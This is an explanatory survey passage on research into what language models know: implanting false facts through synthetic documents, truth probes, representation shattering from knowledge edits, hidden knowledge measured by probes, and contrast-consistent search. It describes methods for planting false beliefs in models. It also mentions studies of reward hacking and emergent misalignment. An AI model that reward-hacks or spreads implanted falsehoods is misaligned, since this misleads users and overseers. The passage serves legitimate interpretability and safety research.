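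When the researchers challenged the models, those trained on documents usually kept asserting the false claim, while prompted models often dropped it. In one test, the researchers told the model that its latest training had included a falsehood and asked it to answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the claim over four turns of conversation. Models trained on documents sometimes argued back, citing details from the invented background.

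The exceptions were again mostly the least plausible facts. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called the law false when asked to find errors in a passage that stated it. Elhelo and colleagues found a similar inconsistency for real facts.

Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and tried four ways of making it reason for longer. None consistently reduced its reliance on those facts. In one transcript the model wrote that 350°F is the usual advice for cakes but still answered 450°F. The test stopped at about 1,200 tokens of reasoning because the model only repeated itself beyond that. A model that can make good use of longer reasoning might do better.

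### Truth probes on implanted facts

To test whether the hidden states had changed too, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 multiple-choice questions about unrelated subjects to separate true statements from false ones. They applied it to pairs of statements such as "cakes bake at 450°F" and "cakes bake at 350°F". The implanted fact passed this test only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false.

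Most facts implanted by training on documents passed the probe test, except for the most implausible. The training had therefore changed the hidden states for both the new claim and the claim it replaced, at a layer around the middle of the network. But facts supplied in a prompt usually passed as well, even though prompted models, unlike trained ones, gave in when challenged. A probe can therefore classify a statement as true even when the model would abandon it under challenge.

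A stricter test included implanted falsehoods in the probe's training data. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each topic. They included the implanted true facts so that the probe couldn't succeed merely by detecting which facts came from synthetic documents.

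This probe detected most of the false facts, but it missed all the invented news items dated after pretraining ended and three of the five dated before. So the implanted facts that don't look like real knowledge are the technical falsehoods and those that contradict basic science or history, while the news items had little or no existing knowledge to overwrite.

However, the probe may have been detecting the style of the synthetic documents rather than their falsehood. The documents contained more words that express surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe seemed to rely partly on features related to how normal a statement is.

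*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) reads the hidden states in a different way. Sutradhar and Roger trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts. Before each document came a prompt that contained the fact in a special tag. They then put a new false fact in the tag and asked questions about it. The original Qwen3-8B used the fact without citing the prompt in 9% of its responses to simple questions. The share rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

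Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates what a hidden state in the middle of the network contributes to the output. It is a refinement of multiplying the hidden state by W:

scores = W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

Here J_ℓ is a matrix that approximates the effect of all the layers after layer ℓ, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies before W. Sutradhar and Roger measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" showed up in these scores. In the original model, these words showed up much more strongly than usual when the tag contained a false fact. In the trained model, they showed up about as weakly as they did for a true fact.

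Yet the trained model abandoned its facts under pressure more readily than models trained on documents about a single fact, so the internal measurement again did not match the behaviour. Part of the drop may also reflect a general loss of words about falsity, because the documents contained no hedging and the trained model's scores were lower than the original's even for false statements outside the tag.

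Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including cities, Hogwarts and a made-up mineral called orrenite. Models trained on a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, a side effect that standard tests of ability did not detect. The model trained on thousands of tagged facts kept most of this ability. Training on one fact can evidently affect the representations of unrelated things.

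### Representation shattering

Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues studied this kind of damage in a model small enough to examine closely (*Representation Shattering in Transformers*, 2025). They invented a knowledge graph of 2,048 entities arranged in a ring, like the months of the year. The relations were "one step clockwise", "two steps clockwise" and so on, up to four steps in each direction. The same entities also formed two other rings in different random orders, each with its own eight relations, for 24 relations in all. They turned random walks through the graph into sequences of entities and relations, and trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next item.

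The transformer recalled 94–99% of the facts it had seen about the graph, depending on the ring. It did about as well on facts it had to infer, such as an anticlockwise neighbour when it had seen only the clockwise relation. When the researchers projected its hidden states onto a plane, the entities formed a ring in the right order.

They then changed one fact at a time with ROME, which adjusts the weights of an MLP so that a given subject and relation lead to a new object. Even edits that corrected one of the transformer's mistakes lowered its recall of facts by about 22 percentage points on average, and recall fell just as much on the two rings that the edit was not supposed to affect.

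Other edits replaced a correct fact with a false one. To measure the distortion, Nishi and colleagues compared the distances between every pair of entities before and after the edit:

R = ‖D_after − D_before‖ / ‖D_before‖

D is the matrix of all these distances, and ‖D‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. R is 0 if nothing moves and 1 if every distance doubles. The table gives approximate averages by the number of steps between the old object and the new one.

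| Distance of the edit | Recall lost (percentage points) | Distortion R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 2 | 1.8 |
| 2 steps | 67 | 22 |
| 3 steps | 76 | 26 |
| 4 steps | 75 | 28 |

Nishi and colleagues call this representation shattering. They argue that the ring lets the transformer work out many facts from one arrangement, so forcing an entity into the wrong place disrupts the rest.

R alone doesn't show that the ring has lost its shape. An R of 22 means the distances became at least 21 times as large overall, but stretching a ring evenly would leave every entity in order. This may be why an R of 1.8 came with so little loss of accuracy. The plots are better evidence of shattering, since the ring visibly breaks up as the edits get larger. Across the edits that corrected mistakes, R accounted for about 90% of the variation in accuracy, but the distortion may not have caused the errors, since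 a more drastic change to the weights could have produced both. Nishi and colleagues consider the evidence for a causal link compelling, though they don't claim to have proved it.

A similar effect appeared in Llama 3 8B, whose hidden states arrange the months in a ring. The researchers used a related editing method to insert false statements, for example that the month eight months after January is August. With 36 such edits, the further the false months were from the true ones, the more distorted the ring became and the lower the model scored on a general reasoning test. The effect was milder than in the small transformer, since it took dozens of contradictory edits instead of one.

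### What instruction tuning leaves in place

Developers usually train a base model, which has only learned to predict text, to follow instructions and hold a conversation, rather than editing facts one by one. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models from the Llama and Mistral families with the versions that had received this training.

The researchers began by locating the hidden states that matter for judging a simple statement. They ran the model on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and saved the hidden states. They then ran it on "The city of Seattle is in France", replacing one hidden state with the saved one from the same token and layer. If this made "TRUE" more probable relative to "FALSE", that hidden state carried relevant information. They repeated this for every token and layer to map which hidden states matter.

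The maps for Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version were nearly identical, with correlations of 0.98 or higher on seven sets of statements. These correlations slightly overstate the similarity, because Du and colleagues set the lower half of the range of values to zero before comparing the maps, which hides small differences. The method shows only where knowledge is present, although they describe the maps as showing where it is stored.

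The researchers also moved hidden states between the two models. States from the base model nearly always worked in the instruction-tuned model, but the reverse often failed. Instruction tuning seems to preserve the old representations of facts and add new ones that the base model can't use.

The base model's truth direction, which is the difference between its average hidden state for true statements and its average for false ones, also still worked after instruction tuning. A probe built from this direction classified statements in the instruction-tuned model with 81–99% accuracy, within four percentage points of a probe built from that model's own direction on all six sets of statements. Adding the base model's direction to the instruction-tuned model's hidden states also changed that model's true-or-false answers about as effectively as adding its own direction.

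Unlike the truth direction, the direction for refusing requests did not transfer between the two models, despite their similarity. Adding the instruction-tuned model's own refusal direction made it refuse every harmless request in the test, while adding the base model's made it refuse only 8%. Pretraining therefore seems to create the truth direction, and little in instruction tuning seems to require changing it. This applies to short, unambiguous statements about topics such as cities and chemical symbols, and the result might differ for contested or obscure facts.

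### Role-play and training a character

A model can also state falsehoods because it is playing someone who believed them. A model playing Charles Darwin may say that light travels through an invisible substance called the luminiferous aether, as physicists of his time believed. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether such role-playing changes the readings of truth probes.

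They used ten historical figures and five generic characters from past eras. For each, they collected false statements that the character would have believed and others on the same topics that the character would have rejected. They made Llama 3.3 70B adopt the characters by using a system prompt, by putting biographical facts in the prompt, and by fine-tuning the model on 300 questions answered in character. They also tried a longer procedure called Open Character Training, in which the model learns from a written description of the character's outlook and then from the character's reflections on itself.

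For comparison, they included emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of harmful text makes a model behave badly in general. The harmful text was bad medical advice, and they tested claims that have little to do with medicine, such as denials of historical atrocities.

The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers scaled the probe's scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They made the model state a falsehood, replied that many experts disagree, and recorded whether it stood by the claim. In a separate test, they checked whether it reasoned from the claim when answering a related question.

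| Training | Rise in probe score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a character's answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model spoke convincingly as the character and gave the character's identity 98% of the time. But its representations of the character's false beliefs moved only slightly towards those of true statements, and it usually retracted these beliefs when challenged, often while staying in character. Prompting also changed the model's statements but had little effect on its representation of truth.

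In the hidden states, falsehoods that the character would have believed still scored higher than those the character would have rejected. This held for all 15 characters, under both prompting and ordinary fine-tuning. Sturgeon and colleagues interpret this as a small, selective shift that falls well short of representing the claims as true.

After Open Character Training, the model also denied modern facts unknown to the character more often than the original model did, by 37.5 percentage points. The training changed the truth direction itself, whose average cosine similarity to the original model's was 0.40, compared with 0.82 after ordinary fine-tuning on a character. The stability that Du and colleagues found therefore does not hold for all fine-tuning.

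The results for emergent misalignment are harder to compare with the others because the statements were different. However, characters trained with the same recipe and amount of data as the misaligned models still showed smaller changes than those models, so the amount of training doesn't explain the gap.

These findings on prompting seem to conflict with those of Slocum and colleagues, whose prompts led a standard probe to classify false facts as true. The prompts' different purposes may explain this. Slocum and colleagues selected the most convincing of 20 arguments for one particular fact, while Sturgeon and colleagues described a person and an era. A prompt to play Darwin, for example, need not include any evidence that the aether exists.

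Document training also does not change everything a developer might want it to change. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour. It reports that reward hacking still caused emergent misalignment.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

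Synthetic documents repeat a fact thousands of times, but in ordinary instruction tuning a fact may appear only once, inside an example answer, and the model may never have learned it. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, showed in controlled experiments that fine-tuning on facts the base model did not know leads to more false answers to questions about other facts.

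Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tried to prevent this by removing unknown facts from the example answers. They split each answer into separate claims and had a stronger model write five questions about each factual claim. The base model, Qwen3-4B, answered every question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions produced an answer supporting it and no more than two produced an answer contradicting it. About 79% of the factual claims passed. The stronger model then rewrote each answer without the unknown claims, or replaced it with a refusal if too little remained.

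The model was asked for biographies of 500 people. After training on the original answers, it declined to write four of them, and 36% of the claims in the rest had support in Wikipedia. After training on the rewritten answers, it declined 252, and 56% of the claims had support. The number of supported claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561, while the number of unsupported claims fell by more, from roughly 9,000 to 2,000.

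The rewriting changed several things at once, so Becker and colleagues separately varied only the share of known claims among the factual claims in the training answers. They kept the prompts and the number of refusals in the training data the same.

| Known claims in training | Supported claims, varied topics | Supported claims, biographies | Biographies declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.7% | 51.8% | 214 |
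| 50% | 78.7% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 79.0% | 39.1% | 4 |

Removing the unknown claims made a large difference, but raising their share from half to all made almost none. All three models were trained on the same 302 refusals, but only the one trained without unknown claims learned to refuse often. A plausible explanation is that the other two were also trained on many confident answers to questions they couldn't answer, which taught them to guess. If so, fine-tuning on unknown facts mainly changes when a model answers rather than refuses.

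*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) proposes a different mechanism, in which learning new facts interferes with the representations of old ones, so that the model can no longer produce facts it used to know. Both mechanisms could be real. Becker and colleagues did not examine hidden states, so their results can't rule out interference. Interference may also make a fact harder to recall without erasing it. One could check this by applying Calderon and colleagues' test for encoded facts before and after fine-tuning, since a fact that is only harder to recall should still pass.

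## Do models encode more facts than they state?

If a model can lose the ability to state a fact but still encode it, its answers will show fewer facts than it encodes. To measure the difference, one has to score the same answers both from the model's outputs and from its hidden states.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones. How well the probes worked depended heavily on which token's hidden state they used. In the response "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the most informative states are those at "Hartford". When Mistral-7B-Instruct answered trivia questions, a probe at the end of the exact answer reached an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 for a probe at the end of the whole response and 0.75 for the best score based on outputs. Probes transferred between sets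 of factual questions, but a probe trained on one kind of task rarely did better than output probabilities on another.

The researchers then sampled 30 responses to each question and used the probe to choose one. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions, such as those where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally the right one. They had sorted the questions by how the model answered them, so ordinary decoding was bound to do badly on these groups. They compared the probe only with greedy decoding, a random choice and a majority vote. Ranking the 30 responses by probability might have found many of the same right answers without using hidden states.

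### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, wanted a definition of knowledge that applies to hidden states and outputs alike. They define it relative to a scoring method S, which is any rule that uses the model to give a number to an answer. For a question q, let A be the set of correct answers, including different wordings such as "NYC" and "New York City", and let B be the set of plausible incorrect ones. Then

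K = (1 / (|A| |B|)) Σ_a Σ_b 1(S(q, a) > S(q, b))

where a runs over A and b runs over B. K is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher than the incorrect one, and a tie counts as a failure. The full definition also averages K over every way of wording the question. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if K is exactly 1 and 0 otherwise, so it requires every correct answer to score above every incorrect one.

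A scoring method is external if it uses only the probabilities that the model outputs, and internal if it can also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if

mean K (internal method) > max over external methods of mean K + Δ

where Δ is a margin that rules out differences due to chance. A single internal method is enough to show hidden knowledge, but it has to beat every external one. Nobody can try every external method, so in practice the evidence is only as strong as the external methods in the comparison. The study used three of them.

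The simplest is the probability that the model would write the answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its n tokens:

P(a | q) = Π p(a_i | q, earlier tokens of a)

Each extra token lowers this product, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. The second method corrects for length by taking the nth root, P_norm = P^(1/n). An answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02 has a P of 0.01 and a P_norm of 0.1.

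The third method, P(True), prompts the model with the question and a proposed answer, to be classified as correct or incorrect. The score is the probability of "correct" when "incorrect" is the only alternative. The method is still external, but the model has to recognise the answer instead of producing it.

### The Volvo B58

One question in the study was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?". The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table gives the scores for six answers, obtained using Gemma 2 9B.

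| Answer | Correct? | Probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

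Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. By probability, "Volvo" scores higher than every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so K is 3/8. By P(True), "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", and "Volvo" scores higher than two, so K is 5/8. The probe scores the correct answer higher in all eight pairs, so its K* is 1.

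The result depends on the wrong answers as much as on the right ones. If the comparison had included only "Volvo" and "BMW engines", all four methods would have been correct. Sampling answers from the model is an easy way to find wrong answers that it is likely to give, such as "BMW".

K also doesn't depend on how large the differences in score are. The probe scores "Volvo" only 0.015 higher than "BMW Group", and an ordinary classifier would have labeled all six answers wrong because none scores above 0.5. A probe could also get a perfect K on this question by favoring answers that contain a word from the question, since both right answers do and none of the wrong ones do. The evidence therefore has to come from the whole set of questions.

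### How the study worked

Gekhman and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions per model. The questions came from Wikidata triples with four relations: whom a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. Such questions usually have one clear answer, which is harder to guess than a capital city because there are only about 200 capitals.

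The candidate answers to each question were the model's greedy answer and 1,000 more sampled from it. For 64% of the questions, the samples didn't include the reference answer, so it was added to the candidates. The study used only one wording of each question, so it doesn't test whether the rankings hold when the questions are paraphrased.

Another language model, Qwen2.5 14B, graded the answers. The researchers checked 1,080 of its grades by hand and estimated that it was more than 99% accurate. Because wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1, better evidence of its reliability is that 91–100% of the answers it marked correct were correct, depending on the relation. Grading by exact match would have found only 19–40% of the correct answers.

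The internal method was a linear probe on the hidden state after the model had processed the question and the answer. If such a probe is trained on a model's ordinary answers, the correct ones come mostly from questions that are easy for the model, so the probe may learn only to separate easy questions from hard ones.

To avoid this, the researchers trained only on questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding. They paired each correct answer with an incorrect one, sampled in a way that made improbable tokens more common. The training set had 2,000 questions, 500 for each relation, and they removed any that overlapped with the test set.

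The probe could have learned to measure probability instead of correctness, because the model assigned a high probability to every correct answer in the training set but not to many of the incorrect ones. However, a probe that had learned only this would rank answers much as P(a | q) does, and this probe's results were quite different.

### The size of the gap

In all twelve comparisons, one for each combination of model and relation, the probe had a higher average K than all three external methods, and each difference was statistically significant. The same was true of K*. On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than that of the best external method, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. These percentages are relative. If the best external K were 0.5, a 40% gap would mean an internal K of 0.7, not that the model fails to state 40% of the facts it knows.

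P(True) was always the best external method. It did especially well with Llama, which is why Llama's gap is so small. The probe's lead over the other two methods was considerably larger. So Llama can recognise many answers that it is unlikely to write. By the study's definition, this knowledge is not hidden, because it can be elicited by asking the model to check each candidate.

The results support the claim that these three models encode more about the four relations than the usual output scores show. Researchers disagree about what a successful probe detects. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) could often predict whether a model would answer correctly about as well from another model's hidden states as from its own. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, whether or not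 it is true. The comparison also favours the probe because it was trained on thousands of graded answers, while the external methods had no training. An external method with similar training might have narrowed the gap.

All three models are small by current standards. Calderon and colleagues based their high estimates of encoded facts for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on prompts, not on hidden states.

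### Right answers that never appear

For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. The models probably did not know most of these facts, but in some cases the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong answer when the researchers added it to the sampled answers.

On average, 7.2% of all questions met three conditions: no correct answer appeared in the samples, the reference answer had a probability below 0.01, and the probe's K* was 1. This is roughly one in eight of the questions with no correct sample.

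An answer with a probability of 0.01 would almost certainly appear at least once in 1,000 samples, but one with a probability of 0.001 would be missing 37% of the time (0.999^1000). So an answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples could still appear with more sampling, though a user who asks once or twice would be very unlikely to see it.

Luck could account for some of these cases, because some questions, such as the one about the Volvo B58, had few distinct answers. A random score would rank the reference answer first one time in five against four wrong answers, but only one time in 201 against 200. For the questions about spouses, the number of answers that the researchers had to grade implies an average of roughly 200 per question, so luck is unlikely to explain most of the 7.2%.

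Adding the reference answer raised the probe's K* in all twelve comparisons, but it never raised K* for ranking by probability, P(a | q), and lowered it in several. The lack of improvement makes sense, because an answer that never appears in 1,000 samples will hardly ever be the most probable one. K* fell when the model had ranked another wording of the right answer first but gave the reference wording a very low probability.

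### Choosing an answer with the probe

If a probe ranks answers better than the model's own probabilities do, it could be used to choose the model's answer. The table gives the percentage of questions each method gets right when choosing from the 1,000 samples.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Most frequent answer | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
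| Most probable answer | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Probe | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Probe, with reference answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice from the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

The probe raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. This gain is real but small for a method that needs 1,000 samples, and choosing the most probable answer achieved nearly half of it. The comparison also leaves out P(True), the best of the external methods, so it doesn't show how much of the gain requires access to hidden states.

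When the researchers added the reference answer wherever it was missing, accuracy rose to 32.0%. This test is only diagnostic, because it requires knowing the right answer in advance, but it shows that the probe would often have chosen correctly if the model had generated that answer. For these questions, the obstacle is getting the model to generate the right answer, and drawing more samples in the same way would be a slow solution.

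The last row shows that a right answer was among the samples for 44.3% of the questions. So for about 21% of the questions, the model produced a right answer at least once but the probe chose a different one. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model may have been guessing in these cases. Across 1,000 samples, a model can name the right record label by luck.

Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained the least from the probe, only one percentage point. This is possible because K counts every pair, while accuracy depends only on which answer ranks first. Moving a right answer from fiftieth place to second can raise K a lot without changing the top answer.

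### Near the top of the output

People also use "unexpressed knowledge" in a weaker sense, for cases where the right answer is among the most probable outputs but not first. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, give the example of a model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington state while giving "Olympia" a high probability. They measured how common this is with a version of Hits@k that counts a question as a hit if one of the k most probable next tokens matches the right answer. For Llama-3-8B on questions from DBpedia, a knowledge graph based on Wikipedia, Hits@1 was 17.2% and Hits@5 was 57.9%.

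Checking whether the answer is among the top five tokens doesn't require the hidden states, because the model's output includes those tokens' probabilities. Suppose "Seattle" comes first, "Olympia" second and eight other cities in Washington below them. "Olympia" ranks above eight of the nine wrong answers, so K is 0.89 using the output alone. Gekhman and colleagues would count this as external knowledge. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that in a test of logical reasoning, most of what a probe could detect was also in the output logits.

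A hit in the top five may also be a guess, because a model can encode useful information about the answer without encoding the fact itself. If it can narrow each answer down to five cities but ranks those five at random, its Hits@1 will be about 20% and its Hits@5 will be 100%.

The matching rule makes accidental hits even more likely. Because a token is often only part of a word, Tao and colleagues accepted any token that shares three consecutive characters with the answer. For example, "other" would count as a hit for "Christopher" because both contain "her".

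Some of the results look more like accidental matches than memory. With k = 100, Llama-3-8B scored 90.5% on questions about the most popular entities in DBpedia and 87.1% on those about the least popular. With greedy decoding, its accuracy was 9.8% for the most popular entities and almost half that, 5.1%, for the least popular. Tao and colleagues conclude that the model retains facts about obscure entities but often fails to express them. It seems at least as likely that a list of 100 tokens will usually contain three matching characters, whether or not the model knows the answer. On questions about popular books, Llama-3-8B scored 67.8% on the same measure, while the much larger Llama-3-70B scored only 44.2%.

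A second experiment provides better evidence, because the model had to write the answer. The prompts allowed it to reply "unsure", and Tao and colleagues blocked the tokens for that reply. On the popular DBpedia entities, accuracy rose from 9.8% to 13.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 11.2% to 23.0% for Llama-3-70B. The option to abstain had therefore suppressed some right answers, but for Llama-3-8B there were far fewer of these than the Hits@5 of 57.9% would suggest. Blocking abstentions will also produce more wrong answers, which these accuracy figures don't count.

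Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about people, places and works. They looked at the cases in which the right answer's first token did not rank first in the output. They multiplied the hidden states in the middle and later layers by the unembedding matrix, and compared the right token's best score with those of up to eight decoys. The decoys were the first tokens of answers to other questions about the same relation. Unlike a simple top-five count, this comparison controls for a general preference for, say, city names.

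The right token ranked above all eight decoys in 23–42% of these failures, depending on the model. A random choice among the nine tokens would be right 11% of the time. A probe trained to make the same comparison succeeded in 27–31% of failures, and an identical probe trained on random labels succeeded in 10–15%. However, the methods often succeeded on different questions. The first method, a version of it with a correction fitted for each layer, and the trained probe all succeeded in only 10–16% of failures.

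This test is less demanding than K* because the decoys need not include the wrong answer the model prefers, and the first token may not identify the answer, since San Diego and San Francisco both begin with "San". Still, the test shows that the right answer can be easier to find inside these models than chance would explain, even when they are about to begin a different answer.

### Knowing that a question has no answer

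A model can also encode that a question is unanswerable. This differs from hidden knowledge of a fact, because there is no right answer to store or rank. A model could classify a question about next century's elections as unanswerable without encoding anything about politics. It could also classify a question about a singer's record label as answerable without encoding the answer.

An informal experiment from 2026 tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 3,369 questions, about 1,030 of which were unanswerable, including predictions, hypothetical questions and matters of opinion. A linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two groups, so a probe that always gave the same answer would score 50%. The model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable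 questions.

The model also abstained on 27% of the answerable questions. If we count each abstention as a judgment that the question is unanswerable, the model's own balanced accuracy is about 48%, no better than chance. The probe's direction did not explain the failures to abstain either. On average, the unanswerable questions that the model answered lay slightly further on the unanswerable side than those on which it abstained.

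The comparison is not entirely fair, because abstaining on an answerable question is sensible if the model lacks the answer, and describing several views on a matter of opinion is not a failure. The answerable questions came from existing quiz datasets, while other researchers had collected the unanswerable ones separately, so the probe may have relied partly on differences in subject and style. A small language model classified the responses as abstentions or answers, and the researchers checked only 15 of its classifications. They did not test whether changing the hidden states along the probe's direction makes the model abstain more often, so the experiment doesn't show that this information affects whether the model answers.

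## Do probes detect knowledge of facts or something else?

A probe can separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones without detecting knowledge of any fact. For example, it might detect only how familiar the subject of a question is. Claims about hidden knowledge depend on ruling out explanations like this one.

### Early truth probes

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell claimed that a model's hidden states indicate whether a statement is true. They collected statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements, and made most of the false ones by inserting a random wrong value, as in "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". They trained a small neural network, called a probe, on the hidden states for five topics and tested it on the sixth. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues repeated the experiment and got almost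 the same results. At the best layer of Llama 2-7B, the probe classified about 83% of statements correctly, while a model prompted to label them was correct on only 54–56%.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) made the stronger claim that sufficiently large models represent truth linearly, so that true and false statements differ along a single direction. The paper supported this claim with plots, probes and some causal evidence.

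Such a direction may exist because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so a model can predict a passage better if it encodes whether the passage has been true so far. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text with this pattern. The model memorised individual facts within a few steps, but its hidden states took much longer to separate true statements from false ones.

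Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argued in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that truth probes may fail on new kinds of statement and so may not show what a model believes. Negation is a simple example. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) fitted a direction to affirmative statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. The direction had an AUROC of 0.98 on other affirmative statements but only 0.08 on negated ones, so it nearly always scored false negated statements above true ones. It may have reflected whether words such as "Sun" and "star" belong together, as they do in both "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is not a star". A direction fitted to both affirmative and negated statements reached 0.95 on the negated ones. The hidden states therefore contained information about truth, but affirmative statements alone were not enough to isolate it.

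### Contrast-consistent search

All these probes need people to label statements as true or false, which they can't do when they don't know the answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labels. It relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be right answers to a clear question.

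For each question, they write one text in which the answer is "Yes" and another in which it is "No", and save the model's hidden state for each. They subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state, so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting which word is there. A linear probe then converts the two states into p⁺, the probability that the "Yes" text is true, and p⁻, the probability that the "No" text is true. Training minimises

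L = (1/n) Σ [(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²]

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that answers 0.5 to everything would also minimize this term, so the second term is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is close to 0. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0.25.

Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ on every question leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss can't determine which side of the probe means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy on the test set. Across five models and ten datasets, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the models' ordinary outputs and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Most of the datasets tested skills such as classifying reviews or choosing the ending of a story, and few tested recall of facts.

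Burns and colleagues also tested contrast-consistent search with prompts that began with several wrongly answered questions. These prompts lowered the accuracy of one model's outputs from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of contrast-consistent search rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

However, a probe can also satisfy the loss by detecting any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal. The probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question does, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms would be zero for every question, although the probe would not have answered any of them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary properties can satisfy the loss in this way. They also ran experiments in which contrast-consistent search and similar methods found some other prominent property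 instead of knowledge. They suspect that future methods without labels will also struggle to tell a model's own knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

### Errors based on real associations

Training with labels avoids this problem, but labels don't determine what a probe detects either. A model may wrongly answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often occur together in its training data. If it has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston, it may just guess that she was born in Portland. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* calls the first error an associated hallucination and the second an unassociated hallucination, and tests whether probes can detect both.

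The researchers turned about 12,300 Wikidata triples into prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Llama-3-8B completed 3,506 of them correctly. For each error, they ran the model again while blocking attention to the subject's name, and measured how much the output probabilities changed with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

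P and Q are the probabilities before and after blocking, and the sums run over all tokens. If there were only two possible tokens and "Chicago" fell from 0.8 to 0.2, the divergence would be 0.19. If it fell only to 0.7, the divergence would be 0.007. The researchers called an error associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers. This gave 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

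They then trained probes to separate correct answers from each kind of error. The table gives AUROCs for these probes and for two simpler predictors, the probability of the answer and the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page.

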